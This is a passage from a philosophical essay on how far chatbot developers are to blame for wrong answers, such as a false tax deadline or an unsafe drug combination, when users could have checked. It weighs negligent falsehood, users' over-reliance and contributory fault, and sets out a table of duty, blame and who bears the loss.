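The swindler is an imperfect comparison for a developer, because he wants his victims to believe something false and the developer usually does not. A closer comparison is a person who tells what Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, calls a "negligent falsehood", a false claim made without enough care to find out whether it is true. In her example, a public health official remembers hearing that COVID-19 rates are falling and announces it at a press conference without checking. A bartender who says the same thing to a friend is perhaps not negligent.

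The official needs to take more care than the bartender, partly because listeners expect a public health official to have checked, so few of them will check for themselves. The bartender's friend may well treat the remark as gossip.

A speaker can also reasonably take less care when listeners will check what he says. A clerk can spend less time on figures that an auditor will recheck line by line than on figures that go straight to the printer. A liar can't make this argument, because he hopes nobody will check.

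In the earlier example, 1,000 users get a wrong tax deadline, each has $500 at stake, and the developer could remove the error for $100,000. If 90 percent check and catch the error, the other 100 users lose $50,000 in total. Leaving aside the time users spend checking, the developer could reasonably decide against the fix. If only 10 percent check, 900 users lose $450,000, and the developer is careless not to fix the error.

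Users' behavior can therefore limit what a developer has to do, but the limit depends on what the developer could reasonably have expected of users in general before anything went wrong. If it should have known that only 10 percent would check, it can't excuse itself afterwards by saying that one of the 900 could have looked up the date. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that a developer would be unwise to count on 90 percent of users to check.

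Some developers might be closer to the swindler than to the clerk. Webber discusses what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true and hides that indifference. The people who promote a chatbot might have such indifference to hide, although the chatbot itself has none. If managers advertised an assistant for questions about medicines without caring whether its answers were right, they would have little reason to blame users for believing the advertisements. The law of deceit also covers recklessness about the truth, and a victim's carelessness doesn't defeat the claim.

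### A user who knows the risk and declines to check

The best case for a real reduction in the developer's responsibility involves a user who knows about the risk and could easily check but decides not to. Suppose the designer has read that her assistant is giving people wrong tax deadlines this year. A button below its answer opens the tax authority's page, and she considers pressing it but doesn't bother. Suppose also that the developer has known about the error for weeks and has carelessly left it in place. If the developer hadn't been careless, providing the button might have been enough, and the developer would have had no fault that her decision could reduce.

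She knowingly risked her own money, so she has less right to resent the developer than someone who suspected nothing. The developer also seems less responsible for her penalty. Ignoring an easy way to check a known error is neither normal nor proper, so on Mackie's approach her choice is one of the causes of the loss, not just part of the background.

But the developer was just as careless as it would have been if she had never read about the error. It left the chatbot able to give anyone the false date, and it did not know which users had seen the news. Her choice makes the developer less responsible for her penalty, but no less to blame for leaving the error in place.

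Few users are in her position, because the standard notice gives them no reason to doubt a particular answer. A more realistic example is an accountant who has caught the tool giving wrong deadlines and uses it for the next client anyway.

### Duty, blame and payment in the two cases

These are moral judgments about the two invented cases, and courts might decide some of them differently.

| Case | Developer's duty | Developer's blame | Who should bear the loss |
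|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, no other date in sight | Reasonable care over routine dates | Full | The developer |
| Tax, letter open on the desk | The same | The same for its carelessness, but less responsibility for this penalty | The designer, for all or nearly all of it |
| Medicine, blank box | Reasonable care over common drug combinations | Full | The developer, perhaps with a small deduction |
| Medicine, plain warning on the box | The same | The same for its carelessness, but somewhat less responsibility for this injury | Mostly the developer, partly the man |

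The developer's duty is the same in both versions of each case because the developer owed it before anyone asked the question. The developer does owe more care when the chatbot answers questions about drug combinations than when it answers questions about tax dates.

The developer is also equally to blame for being careless in both versions, but its responsibility for this particular loss differs. If the letter was open on the designer's desk, her failure to look at it explains most of the loss, and she has little ground for asking the developer to pay. If there was no letter, she made at most a small mistake, and it would be fair for the developer to pay the whole penalty. A court might still award her nothing, because her loss is purely financial.

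The man with the blank box had more at stake than the designer, which might justify a small deduction. If the box had carried a plain warning, a deduction of about 30 percent would seem fair, but the developer would be just as much to blame for its carelessness as if the box had been blank.
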